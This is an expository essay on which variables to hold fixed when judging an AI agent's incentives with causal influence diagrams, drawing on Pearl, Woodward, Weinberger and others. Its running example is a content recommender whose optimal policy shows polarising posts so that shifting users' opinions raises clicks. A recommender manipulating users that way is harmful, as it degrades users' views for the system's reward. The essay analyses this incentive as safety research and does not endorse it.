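# Which variables to hold fixed when judging an AI agent's incentives with causal influence diagrams

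## Causal influence diagrams and the meanings of "held fixed"

A causal influence diagram (CID) depicts a decision problem. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and its nodes are decisions that an agent makes, utilities that the agent tries to increase, and chance variables that make up the rest of the world. AI safety researchers use CIDs to work out what a system has reason to do without knowing how it works inside. For example, they can examine whether a content recommender gains by shifting its users' opinions, or whether an agent's choices would respond to a shutdown instruction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

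Two analysts can agree on every arrow of a diagram and still disagree about the agent's incentives. For example, suppose a recommender's polarising posts change what users think, and users click more once their opinions have hardened. One analyst holds users' opinions fixed, compares a polarising post with a neutral one, and finds that the polarising post gets no more clicks. The other lets opinions change in response to the post and finds a large gain. Both calculated correctly, but they compared different pairs of cases because the question "does the recommender gain from polarising posts?" didn't specify which pair to use. Incentive questions in general require a comparison between two cases, so an analyst has to say what is held fixed between them and how.

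### Structural causal models

Calculating numerical results from a diagram also requires a structural causal model (SCM), which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adopts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM has endogenous variables, which the model explains, and exogenous variables, which stand for whatever the model leaves out. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value from its parents in the graph and its own exogenous variable. The model also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are its only source of chance. A *setting* assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Given a setting, the equations determine the endogenous variables one after another. The probability of an event is the total probability of the settings in which it happens.

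Everitt and colleagues require exogenous variables to be independent of one another and each to affect only one variable. But *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) allows one exogenous variable to affect several. For example, a patient's age might affect both the doctor's prescription and the patient's recovery. Under Everitt and colleagues' convention, the analyst must draw age as a separate variable.

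An intervention replaces a variable's equation and leaves the other equations and the distribution over settings unchanged. Setting a variable X to the value x, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x. A soft intervention uses a different equation instead of a constant. The value that another variable Y takes in the altered model is its *potential response*, here written Y(X = x).

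*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains these terms with the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Whether the lecture is online (L) affects attendance (A), and both affect test performance (T). To use invented numbers, suppose that a student attends (A = 1) if the lecture is not online (L = 0) and the student is well, and that T = 50 + 20A + 10L. Illness is the exogenous variable. A student who is well attends the offline lecture and scores 70. Under do(L = 1), the same student stays at home, so A(L = 1) = 0 and T(L = 1) = 60.

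A *nested counterfactual* combines the two runs. T(A(L = 1)) is the score the student would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. We find it by running the equations with L = 1, which gives A = 0, and then running them again with L = 0 and A set to 0. The result is 50. Going online therefore lowers this student's score by 20 points through its effect on attendance. The total loss is only 10 points, because online access itself adds 10. For a student who is ill, the score with the lecture offline and T(A(L = 1)) are both 50. That student would not attend either way, so going online doesn't change the score through attendance.

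### Adding an agent

Every variable in an SCM is set by an equation, which leaves no room for a choice. Influence diagrams, an older tool of decision analysis, have decision nodes, but their arrows need not be causal. A CID combines the causal arrows of an SCM with the decision nodes of an influence diagram. It is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are chance variables, decisions and utilities, and no arrows leave the utility nodes. Unlike other arrows, those into a decision show which variables the agent observes before it decides. It does not observe any others.

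A structural causal influence model (SCIM) consists of a CID, an equation for every variable except the decisions, and a distribution over the exogenous variables. The agent sets the decisions by choosing a *policy*, a rule that gives a decision for each *decision context*, meaning each combination of values that the agent may observe. The policy can also use its own exogenous variable, which lets the agent randomise. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utilities, and a model may have several optimal policies.

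Choosing a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM. The decision becomes one more variable with an equation, so the earlier points about interventions and nested counterfactuals apply to it. Until a policy is chosen, a question such as "what would the agent do if this observation changed?" has no answer, because the model does not specify how the agent reacts. The answer may also differ from one policy to another, so the definitions of incentives refer to what holds under every optimal policy.

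This analysis works only if the arrows are causal. Everitt and colleagues construct pairs of diagrams that agree on the joint distribution of all the variables, whatever policy the agent adopts. In one pair, a variable X affects utility, but only one of the diagrams has the arrow for this effect. An analyst using the other diagram will wrongly conclude that the agent has nothing to gain by controlling X, and couldn't discover the error by observing the agent under different policies, however much data they collected.

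Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the framework by adding constraints on what the agent may choose and allowing root variables (variables with no parents) that have neither an equation nor a distribution. An analyst must also choose values for these root variables and hold them fixed when computing any expected utility.

### A recommender with four variables

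A small version of the content recommender in *Agent Incentives* will serve as the standard case. The recommender chooses D = 1, a polarising post, or D = 0, a neutral one. The user arrives with an earlier opinion B, which is polarised (B = 1) with probability 0.2 and otherwise not (B = 0). The recommender does not observe B, so no arrow runs from B to D. The user's later opinion is O = max(D, B): it is polarised if the user was polarised already or has just seen the polarising post. Clicks are U = 3O − D. A polarised opinion brings three clicks, and the polarising post itself puts the user off by one. (U counts clicks above or below some usual level, so a negative value would make sense.)

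The arrows are D → O, B → O, O → U and D → U. Only B is random, so there are two settings of B to work through.

| Post | User with B = 0 (probability 0.8) | User with B = 1 (probability 0.2) | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0, neutral | O = 0, U = 0 | O = 1, U = 3 | 0.6 |
| D = 1, polarising | O = 1, U = 2 | O = 1, U = 2 | 2 |

Since the recommender observes nothing, its policy is a choice of post, or a lottery between the two. A lottery that picks the polarising post with probability p gets 0.6 + 1.4p clicks in expectation, which is largest at p = 1. The only optimal policy is to pick the polarising post every time, even though one user in five would have clicked more on the neutral one.

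### What can stay the same: chance, other variables, rules

Exogenous randomness is the background factor that people most easily forget to hold fixed. Comparing two posts for the same user requires keeping its setting the same for both. Suppose an analyst shows the neutral post to a user with B = 1 and the polarising post to a user with B = 0. The clicks are 3 and 2, so the polarising post seems to reduce clicks. If the users are swapped, the clicks are 0 and 2, and the polarising post seems to increase them. With many users assigned at random, this error averages out when the analyst compares mean clicks. It may persist in a nested counterfactual, where the analyst takes a value from one run and inserts it into another, because the two runs may describe different users.

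Other variables in the diagram also count as background when they are off the path being tested. O is on the path D → O → U, by which the post gains clicks through the user's opinion, but B is not. O is off the path when we test the direct arrow D → U, which represents the click that the polarising post loses. So whether a variable is background depends on the path being tested. The rule in the interventionist theory of causation is to hold variables off the path fixed and let those on it vary.

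The system also has rules, such as O = max(D, B) and the agent's policy. An analyst can change either the value a variable takes on one occasion or the rule that determines its value. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) separates these two kinds of change by giving each rule its own variable, called a *mechanism variable*. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the policy, and the effect of a change can depend on whether it comes before the agent settles its policy, when the agent can still adapt, or afterwards, when it cannot.

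An example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues shows that different incentive questions require different assumptions about the policy. Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast. The value of the forecast to him is the difference between his expected utility with it and without it. This comparison makes sense only if he adapts his policy to each situation, since a rule that relies on the forecast wouldn't show how well he could do without one. To find out whether his watering responds to the weather, one instead keeps his policy fixed and changes the weather, because letting him choose a new policy would answer a different question.

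### Three ways to fix a variable

An analyst can hold a variable fixed in three ways. The first is to *condition* on it, which means looking only at the cases where it has a certain value. The second is to *set* it by intervention. The third is to keep it at whatever value it would take under a *reference decision*, and that value may differ from one setting to the next.

Conditioning and setting come apart when a common cause is at work. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, in which a patient's age, scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, affects both prescription and recovery. The physician gives treatment 0 to patients of age 0.8 and above and treatment 1 to everyone else. On treatment 0 a patient recovers if younger than 0.4; on treatment 1 the patient must be younger than 0.4 − Δ, where Δ lies between 0 and 0.4. Treatment 0 is the better one by construction. Take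 Δ = 0.1:

| | Recovery rate, treatment 0 | Recovery rate, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the treatment received | 0 | 0.375 |
| Set the treatment by intervention | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The ranking reverses for every Δ in the range. Conditioning gives 0 for treatment 0 and 0.5 − 1.25Δ for the other treatment, compared with 0.4 and 0.4 − Δ when intervening. Conditioning on treatment 0 selects the oldest patients, none of whom would recover on either treatment. Intervening replaces the physician's rule but leaves the patients' ages unchanged.

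The gap can be just as wide when the decision-maker is an ordinary manager. In another of their examples, operating errors affect both a store manager's purchases and the store's profit. When the stock is not full, expected profit is 0.1 if the manager chooses to buy nothing, but 0.82 if a program sets the decision to "buy nothing." The figures differ because only the manager's choice is evidence about the errors. An analyst who fills in a model of the store from the manager's records will therefore have the wrong numbers for judging the program.

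Conditioning is still the proper way to treat the decision context, because the agent learns the values of those variables before deciding. But it is a mistake to condition on a variable that one means to hold fixed against the agent's influence.

Setting a variable also differs from keeping it at a reference value. The main source for this distinction is Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin may alter how well the drug works. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If X is treatment, Z is aspirin and Y is recovery, each 0 or 1, then Z = X and Y = X × Z. What does the drug do for this patient, apart from its effect on aspirin?

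If the analyst holds aspirin at 1, recovery goes from 0 without the drug to 1 with it, so the *controlled* direct effect is 1. If the analyst holds aspirin at 0, the controlled direct effect is 0. The *natural* direct effect keeps aspirin at the level the patient would take untreated, which is none, so it is also 0. The indirect effect, found by withholding the drug and giving the aspirin that treatment would have led to, is 0 as well. Yet the total effect of treatment is 1, because the drug and the aspirin work only in combination. In a linear model, the held value would make no difference, and the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total.

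Which of these effects the analyst wants depends on the decision. A doctor thinking of prescribing aspirin to every patient on the drug needs the controlled direct effect at the prescribed dose. A manufacturer who hopes to remove the headaches, and wonders whether the drug would still work, needs the natural direct effect, because future customers will still take aspirin for their own reasons and in different amounts, so no single dose represents them all. In the simplest models, the average natural direct effect is a weighted average of the controlled direct effects, with each level of aspirin weighted by how often it occurs among the untreated.

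In the recommender, we can fix the later opinion O in all three ways. Suppose the user has seen a neutral post. Conditioning on O = 1 raises the probability that B = 1 from 0.2 to 1, since only users who arrived polarised end up polarised. Setting O = 1 leaves that probability at 0.2. Keeping O at its value under the neutral post makes O equal to B, so O is 0 for 80% of users and 1 for the other 20%.

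Effects defined with reference values are hard to measure in the real world. Pearl notes, following the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, that measuring a natural effect directly would mean testing the same people twice, once with the treatment and once without, and that randomising does not remove this requirement. Estimates from ordinary data need further assumptions. With a SCIM, the analyst has the equations and can run the same setting as often as necessary, which avoids this problem, but the answer is only as accurate as the equations.

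A single test may require all three. The test for an instrumental control incentive checks whether a decision affects utility through some variable. It conditions on what the agent has observed, sets an alternative decision by intervention, and gives the variable the value it would take under that alternative, while keeping the actual decision everywhere else.

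## The interventionist rule: fix variables off the path, leave those on it free

Every test of an agent's incentives traces influence along a path that starts or ends at a decision, so the analyst has to know which other variables to hold fixed. The usual rule comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose book *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causes by what changes under interventions. His theory isn't specific to agents, but it applies to CIDs because their arrows are causal claims. His definitions specify when an analyst may draw an arrow and when a chain of arrows carries influence from one end to the other.

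### Direct and contributing causes

Woodward gives two definitions, both relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a *direct cause* of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while further interventions hold every other variable in the set at some value. X is a *contributing cause* of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X changes Y while all variables off that chain are fixed at some value and those on it are free to respond.

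The definition of direct cause tells the analyst where to draw arrows. Fixing every other variable blocks every other route, so any remaining change in Y must come directly from X. In the recommender example, O = max(D, B) and U = 3O − D. With O and B fixed, switching from the neutral post to the polarising one reduces clicks by one, so the arrow D → U belongs in the diagram. With O and D fixed, changing B doesn't change clicks, so there is no arrow B → U, although the user's earlier opinion does affect clicks through the later one.

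The analyst has to fix the other variables by intervention because conditioning on them can mislead, as it did in the clinic. Suppose users who arrive polarised always make one more click than other users, so that U = 3O − D + B. If the analyst sets O = 1, expected clicks are 3.2 with the neutral post and 2.2 with the polarising one, a loss of 1. If the analyst looks only at users who ended up with O = 1, the figures are 4 and 2.2, a loss of 1.8. The second loss is larger because everyone in the neutral group who ended up polarised had arrived polarised, and those users click more anyway.

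A contributing cause has to pass a test of the whole chain because each variable can affect the next without the first affecting the last. Suppose opinions have three levels, 0, 1 and 2. The polarising post moves users from 0 to 1, and only users at level 2 click. The post changes opinions, and a move to level 2 would change clicks, but the post has no effect on clicks because it moves users only to level 1.

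### What counts as an intervention

Suppose that some factor I changes X, and we want to learn from this whether X causes Y. Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, quote the four conditions that Woodward places on I:

- I causes X.
- At certain values of I, X no longer depends on its other causes and depends on I alone.
- Every directed path from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y along a path that avoids X.

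The first condition is obvious, since a manipulation that doesn't change X can't test X's effect. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* show why the others are needed. Air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. As long as pressure controls the needle, the needle's position correlates with storms even though neither affects the other, so the second condition requires the intervention to stop pressure from controlling the needle. A drug trial may fail the third condition if being given a pill makes patients feel better, because recovery then follows treatment even when the drug does nothing. An experimenter who reads the air pressure before setting the needle by hand may violate the fourth, because the chosen position can still correlate with the coming weather.

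That experimenter acts freely, but a free action need not be an intervention. This matters because an older theory, by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, defined a cause as an effective means for a free agent to bring about the effect. An agent's ordinary choice need not be an intervention on its own decision node either, because its policy responds to what it observes, and those observations may bear on utility by another route.

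Within a SCIM, do(X = x) meets the conditions automatically, because it replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. The conditions matter when the numbers come from an experiment. Suppose engineers assign posts to users at random but send a notification with each polarising post, and the notification alone adds one click. The measured gain is then 2.4 clicks, although the post itself adds only 1.4.

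Woodward also requires the intervention to be "possible," in a broad sense. Nobody could change the moon's gravity without disturbing something else that affects the tides, and perhaps no physical process could either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still counts such an intervention as possible because we can use Newtonian theory to predict reliably what would happen to the tides.

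Woodward's theory might seem circular because the four conditions use causal terms. He replies that they concern I's relations to X and Y and presuppose nothing about whether X causes Y. Baumgartner and Drouet object that this still leaves a regress. Under Woodward's definitions alone, justifying the claim that I causes X requires an intervention on I, which requires another variable that causes I, and so on without end. Since everyone accepts that a coin toss can properly assign patients to a drug or a control group, Baumgartner and Drouet conclude that this knowledge must rest on some other account of causation, such as a probabilistic one. An analyst working from a finished CID has already assumed its arrows, so the regress is a problem only for whoever has to defend the diagram.

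### Fixing a variable on the path

The recommender gains from the polarising post along the path D → O → U. Suppose an analyst who wants a clean comparison holds the user's later opinion at O = 1. Moving D from 0 to 1 then lowers clicks from 3 to 2. With O held at 0, the same change lowers them from 0 to −1. Either way, the analyst would predict that the recommender avoids the polarising post. But with O free, the post raises expected clicks from 0.6 to 2.

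Fixing O removes the influence the analyst meant to test and leaves only the arrow D → U. The loss of one click therefore shows only that the post puts users off when their opinions don't change.

The philosophers Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober made the same point with a telephone example, which Weinberger retells in *Path-Specific Effects*. Someone calls a friend, the phone rings, and the friend picks it up. Once the phone is ringing, whether the friend answers doesn't depend on whether this particular person is calling. But it would be absurd to conclude that calling people has no effect on whether they answer.

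Nancy Cartwright disagreed in part, holding that one should fix an intermediate variable for those individuals in whom the cause under study did not produce it. Eells answered with another telephone example. Nine times in ten a call makes the phone ring, and in the remaining cases a device rings it at random. In some series of calls, the device might by coincidence ring the phone every time. Cartwright's rule would fix the ringing in all of these cases, so calling would seem irrelevant to answering, even though a call normally raises the chance of an answer by 0.9. Weinberger agrees with Eells that this is a reason not to fix the ringing. The reason is at least as strong for a CID, because its equations describe how variables depend on one another in general, and a coincidence in one run doesn't change them.

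### Which value to choose for an off-path variable

The user's earlier opinion B is off the path D → O → U, so the analyst should hold it fixed, but the result depends on the value chosen. With B = 1, the later opinion O is 1 whichever post the user sees, and switching to the polarising post lowers clicks from 3 to 2. With B = 0, O follows the post, and the same switch raises clicks from 0 to 2. An analyst who tried only B = 1 would delete the arrow D → O and miss the recommender's incentive to polarise.

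This is why Woodward requires a change at *some* value of the fixed variables. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives the example of a car with a dead battery. Filling the tank makes no difference to whether the motor starts, but we still want to count fuel as a cause because it matters when the battery is charged.

Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, points out that certain regularity theories of causation also require a difference in only some background circumstances, whereas leading probabilistic theories require one in all of them. He thinks either kind of theory could adopt the other's requirement. If we required a difference in all circumstances, the polarising post would not count as a cause of polarised opinions, because it has no effect on users who are already polarised.

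Because the definition requires only "some value", a cause counts even if it operates very rarely. Let q be the probability that a user arrives with B = 0. The polarising post then gains 3q − 1 clicks on average, which is positive only if q is above one third. If one user in a thousand arrived with B = 0, the post would still be a contributing cause of clicks through opinion, but choosing it would lose 0.997 clicks on average. The definition can therefore justify an arrow, but whether the agent has an incentive to use the path also depends on the probabilities.

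For a safety analyst this seems a price worth paying. An arrow that rarely matters will show up as a small number once the analyst calculates expected utilities, whereas a missing arrow hides the influence altogether. (Backup causes call for tighter limits on which values the analyst may choose.)

One can also state the effect separately for each background, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests when causes interact. The polarising post's effect is 2 clicks when B = 0 and −1 when B = 1. Eells wanted causal claims to be about uniform backgrounds like these, and Weinberger quotes him calling the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept." But a recommender that cannot observe B has to choose by the average effect, which is 1.4 clicks.

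### Two routes that cancel

Suppose a polarised opinion brings only one click, so that U = O − D. For a user with B = 0, the neutral post gives 0 − 0 = 0 clicks and the polarising post gives 1 − 1 = 0. The polarising post loses one click directly and gains one through the user's opinion, so the two effects cancel. In the general form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if Y = aX + cZ and Z = bX, then changing X by one unit changes Y by a + bc, which is zero when a = −bc. Here a is −1 and b and c are both 1.

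In such a case X is not a *total cause* of Y, meaning that no intervention on X alone changes Y. But X is a direct cause, because if we hold O at 0 and switch to the polarising post, clicks fall from 0 to −1.

The route through opinion is harder to test. The analyst needs to block the rival route, but that route is the single arrow D → U, which has no variable on it to fix. When the only rival is a direct arrow, Woodward's definition requires only that some intervention on X changes Y for some values of the remaining variables. The recommender meets this condition, because with B = 1 the polarising post lowers clicks from 1 to 0. But the post can't change opinion when B = 1, so the whole change in clicks comes through the direct arrow. The test therefore shows that the post is a cause of clicks, but not whether it works through opinion.

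One remedy is to add a node A for the user's annoyance, with A = D and U = O − A. The rival route is now D → A → U, so the analyst can hold A at 0. With B = 0, the polarising post then raises clicks from 0 to 1.

The alternative is a nested counterfactual, which needs no extra node. The analyst keeps the neutral post in the equation for clicks but gives O the value it would have had under the polarising post. That value is 1, so U = 1 − 0 = 1, again a gain of one click. As Weinberger notes, the analyst need not know what happens along the direct route, or even whether any variables lie on it. The method does require that no variable omitted from that route also affects O. If annoyance hardened people's opinions as well as driving them away, it would be a common cause of O and U, and the analyst would have to add it to the diagram.

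The distinction matters because a total effect of zero may not last. A recommender that dealt only with users who have B = 0 would be indifferent between the two posts. If engineers then made polarising posts less irritating, so that U = O, the recommender would gain a click from each of these users by polarising them. An analyst who looked only at the total effect would have no warning of this change. Path-specific objectives, which count only the effects along chosen paths, also rely on separating the paths.

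### The pill and thrombosis

The best-known case of opposing routes comes from a 1976 paper by Hesslow. Birth-control pills produce a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot. But they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. Do the pills cause thrombosis or prevent it?

To use invented numbers, suppose that half of the women who don't take the pill become pregnant, that none of those who take it do, and that the number of thromboses per 10,000 women is as follows:

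| | Not pregnant | Pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| Without the pill | 1 | 7 |
| With the pill | 4 | 10 |

The average is 4 with or without the pill, so on Woodward's definitions the pill is not a total cause of thrombosis among these women. But if we fix pregnancy at either value, the pill adds 3 cases, so it is a cause along the path that avoids pregnancy. If we add the blood chemical to the diagram and fix it instead, the pill removes 3 cases, so it is also a cause along the path through pregnancy.

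Hitchcock calls the overall result a *net effect* and the results along the separate routes *component effects*. He thinks people hesitate over Hesslow's question because it's unclear which of these they should report. He argues more broadly in his 2003 essay that philosophers have gone wrong by looking for *the* causal relation when there are several, each useful for different purposes.

Weinberger accepts Hitchcock's distinction between net and component effects but objects that it leaves the two unconnected. Hitchcock's component effects correspond, in some models, to Pearl's controlled direct effects, and Hitchcock doesn't say what value to hold pregnancy at. Weinberger uses Pearl's natural direct effect instead.

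The choice makes no difference in the table, because the pill adds 3 cases in both columns. If the pill is especially dangerous during pregnancy, so that the 10 becomes 12, the controlled direct effect is 3 for women who are not pregnant and 5 for those who are. The natural direct effect is 4, since half of the women would be pregnant without the pill, and the indirect effect is −3. These two add up to 1, but the total effect is still 0, since nobody on the pill becomes pregnant.

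Weinberger explains the mismatch. The indirect effect of −3 is the benefit of preventing pregnancy in women who are not taking the pill. Among women who are taking it, preventing pregnancy lowers the average from 8 to 4, a benefit of 4, and this is the figure that balances the direct effect. In general, the total effect equals the direct effect measured from the untreated state plus the indirect effect measured in the treated state. (One can also swap the two states, which here gives 3 − 3.)

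Eells denied that there was any population in which the pill was relevant to thrombosis in two ways. On Weinberger's account, the equations determine what would happen to the same woman if the change in treatment travelled along one route while the other route behaved as though nothing had changed. One therefore doesn't need to find different groups of women in whom different routes operate.

### An arrow that experiments cannot find

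Holding the other variables fixed can fail to reveal an arrow even when there is no other path from the cause to the effect. Eberhardt gives an example in which the effect of s on r depends on a hidden variable w, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The probability that r = 1 is 0.8 if s and w differ and 0.2 if they match. Changing s therefore has a large effect at each value of w, but in opposite directions, so the probability averaged over w is 0.5 whatever s is. If w is not in the chosen set of variables, no intervention on s changes the probabilities for r, so s doesn't count as a direct cause of r.

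This example depends on w being 1 exactly half the time, but Eberhardt's main example doesn't need an even split. A scientist observes x, y and z, where x affects y and y affects z. A hidden variable u affects x and z, and another, v, affects y and z. Eberhardt compares two models, T and C, and x also affects z directly in T but not in C. The models have the same probabilities except when u, x and y are all 1. In that case the probability that z = 1 is 0.8 in C, while in T it is 0.65 if v = 1 and 0.9 if v = 0. Since v = 1 with probability 0.4, the average in T is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8.

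The scientist therefore cannot tell T from C by observation, or by any experiment that sets or randomises one or two of x, y and z. By Woodward's definition, x is not a direct cause of z relative to these three variables. It is a direct cause relative to the larger set that also includes u and v, because in model T, changing x from 0 to 1 while holding u, v and y at 1 lowers the probability that z = 1 from 0.8 to 0.65.

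Eberhardt doesn't claim that the definition is inconsistent. A defender can reply that an arrow doesn't belong in a diagram of the observed variables if it doesn't affect the result of any intervention on them. But a different kind of experiment can detect the arrow. Suppose the scientist raises the probability that y = 1 from 0.8 to 0.85 in cases where x = v = 1, while leaving y subject to its usual causes. Seeing y = 1 when x = 1 is now slight evidence that v = 1, which upsets the averaging. When u = 1 as well, the probability that z = 1 falls to about 0.796 in T and stays at 0.8 in C. Woodward's definition excludes such soft interventions, and Eberhardt is reluctant to admit them because carrying one out may require knowing the structure that the scientist is trying to discover.

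Another reply is to require *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only when the diagram's structure makes them so. This excludes model T, and exact violations are rare in that almost any small change to the probabilities would remove them. But the requirement suits CIDs poorly, because deterministic relations routinely violate faithfulness and a SCIM has a deterministic equation for every variable except the decisions.

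CIDs allow a simpler reply. Under the convention of Everitt and colleagues, an exogenous variable may affect only one other variable, so the analyst must draw u and v as nodes. Applying Woodward's definition then yields the arrow from x to z. But the reply helps only an analyst who knows that u and v exist, and experiments on x, y and z would not have shown that anything was missing.

The missing arrow could matter a great deal if the agent observes more than the analyst does. Suppose x is the agent's decision in model T, the agent wants z = 1, u = 1, and y is held at 1. Without seeing v, the agent succeeds with probability 0.8 whichever action it takes, so an analyst would conclude that the decision doesn't matter. But an agent that sees v can choose x = 0 when v = 1 and x = 1 when v = 0, which raises its probability of success to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.86.

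## Drawing the diagram: which factors become variables

An analyst can hold a factor fixed only if the diagram has a node for it. Whatever the diagram leaves out goes into the exogenous variables, and the analyst cannot test for incentives involving it. A poor choice of nodes can therefore lead to a wrong verdict even if the analyst makes no later mistakes.

### Node or exogenous term

The analyst could have left the user's earlier opinion B out of the recommender diagram by writing O = max(D, E), where E is O's exogenous variable and equals 1 with probability 0.2. Expected clicks would be the same. This works because B affects only O, the recommender doesn't observe B, and nobody has asked about it. If B also affected clicks, or if the recommender observed it, B would need a node.

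The diagram must include the later opinion O if we want to use it to ask whether the recommender gains by shifting opinions. A diagram with only D, B and U would still predict the right number of clicks for each post, because substituting O's equation into the one for clicks gives U = 3max(D, B) − D.

McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* surveys the rules philosophers have proposed for choosing variables. These philosophers all accept that the values of one variable must exclude one another and cover every possibility, and that values of different variables must be able to occur together. "Polarised to the left" and "polarised to the right" should therefore be two values of one variable. If each had its own yes-or-no node, an analyst could set both to "yes" and calculate clicks for a user polarised in both directions at once, which is impossible.

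The analyst may have to choose what counts as possible. In an example that McDonald discusses, someone pulls a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and both tracks lead to the station. If each track has its own variable, the analyst can hold the left track empty, and then whether the train arrives depends on the lever. If one variable represents which track the train takes, the lever makes no difference to whether it arrives. Separate variables make sense only if a second train could have come, since a single train can't occupy both tracks.

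Researchers agree less about which intermediate variables to include. Dmitri Gallow proposes that an analyst may leave out a variable that carries the whole effect of one variable on another, but not one that carries only part of it. McDonald goes further and requires the analyst to add any variable that would carry part of an effect. O must stay under either proposal because the post also affects clicks directly.

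These rules were designed for a general theory of causation, and following them doesn't guarantee that a diagram suits an incentive question. Suppose the analyst adds the node for the user's annoyance, so that D affects U only through annoyance and opinion. There is then no direct arrow from D to U, so O mediates fully by McDonald's definition, and Gallow's rule would let the analyst drop O. For a CID, it is safer to draw every variable whose control is in question.

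### Verdicts that change as variables are added

Leaving out O also creates an arrow from B to U, which disappears when O is added back. This is expected because Woodward defines both direct and contributing causes relative to a chosen set of variables. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that what causes what would then depend on one's perspective.

McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, recounts Woodward's reply that X is a cause of Y without qualification if it is a contributing cause relative to at least one set of variables. This reply works only if adding variables never removes a contributing cause, a property known as monotonicity.

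Strevens argued that monotonicity fails. Suppose a careless experimenter wants to know whether bottled water causes heart disease, and gets people to drink more of it by feeding them salty food. The salt hardens their arteries, so heart disease increases along with water drinking. If the only variables are water and disease, Strevens says, feeding people salt counts as an intervention on water, and water counts as a cause of disease. Once the experimenter adds artery hardening as a variable, feeding people salt no longer counts as an intervention on water, and water no longer counts as a cause of disease.

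Strevens offers a harder case, in which a node for salt is not enough to reveal the problem. Salty food leads people to drink either bottled water or red wine, and the wine protects them from heart disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people get heart disease without the salty food. With it, half drink water, of whom 15% get the disease, and half drink wine, of whom 5% do. The average is still 10%, so salt appears harmless. But the disease rate is 5 points higher among those whom the salt led to drink water, and the experimenter will blame the water unless the diagram also includes wine or arteries.

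Woodward replied that his definition of an intervention refers to causes without qualification. Salt hardens arteries whether or not anyone draws a node for arteries, so feeding people salt was never an intervention on water. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, thinks Woodward is right about what his definition says. Strevens countered that Woodward's reply makes his account circular, since he now defines causes by interventions and interventions by causes. McCain sides with Woodward and rejects Strevens's premise that one variable can stop being a cause because another has stopped being an intervention.

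I find no comfort for careless experimenters in either position.

The notification that engineers sent along with each polarising post spoils their measurement even if the diagram has no node for notifications. Woodward also says only that some set of variables reveals each cause, not which set. Eberhardt's scientist, for example, could not have known that u and v were missing.

### Variables that consist of other variables

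Suppose the analyst splits the later opinion into two topics, O₁ and O₂, and adds a polarisation score S = O₁ + O₂. Only the first topic brings clicks, so U = 3O₁. Raising a user's score from 0 to 1 then gains the recommender three clicks if the change is in O₁ and none if it is in O₂.

Applying do(S = 1) doesn't resolve this, because it sets the total score to 1 while leaving both opinions at 0, which is impossible for any user. Software will still calculate the result, in which clicks stay at 0 and the score appears to have no value.

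Dong (2022) gives a similar medical example in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it. Patients with the same total can have different mixtures and therefore different risks. A trial comparing high and medium totals therefore doesn't measure "the effect of total cholesterol." Dong adds that whether the total is a suitable variable depends on the outcome, and that it might be suitable for studying some other condition. Likewise, if both topics brought three clicks, S could replace O₁ and O₂ without loss.

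The difficulty is more serious when one diagram includes both levels. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem and usually discuss it for minds and brains. Let M be a belief and P the brain state that realises it, and let M* and P* be a later belief and its brain state. M can't change unless P does.

Testing whether M causes P* requires an intervention on M that is independent of any cause of P* acting by a route that avoids M. P is such a cause, and nothing can change M without changing P, so Baumgartner concludes that no such intervention is possible. An intervention on M with respect to M* is possible, because P* realises M* without causing it, so P isn't a cause of M*. But testing whether M directly causes M* also requires holding P fixed while M changes, which is impossible.

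The verdict then depends on what Woodward's definition implies when nobody could run the test. Baumgartner distinguishes four readings and applies each to these two claims and to the claim that every variable causes itself:

| Reading of "X directly causes Y" | Every variable causes itself | M causes P* | M causes M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If* something intervened on X with the rest fixed, Y would change | True | True | True |
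| An intervention on X is possible, and *if* the rest were fixed, Y would change | False | False | True |
| An intervention on X with the rest fixed is possible, and Y changes | False | False | False |
| The claim has a meaning only if such an intervention is possible | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

Baumgartner attributes the third reading to Woodward's 2003 book and the fourth to a 2008 paper. Someone who believes that beliefs have effects, and that variables don't generally cause themselves, wants the answers "false, true, true," but none of the readings gives them.

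Woodward amended his conditions for interventions in 2015. Dong reports that, under the amended conditions, an intervention may influence the effect through the physical basis of the variable being tested. A change that alters a belief and its brain state together can then count as an intervention on the belief. Anyone defending the claim that M causes M* would also have to drop the requirement to hold P fixed.

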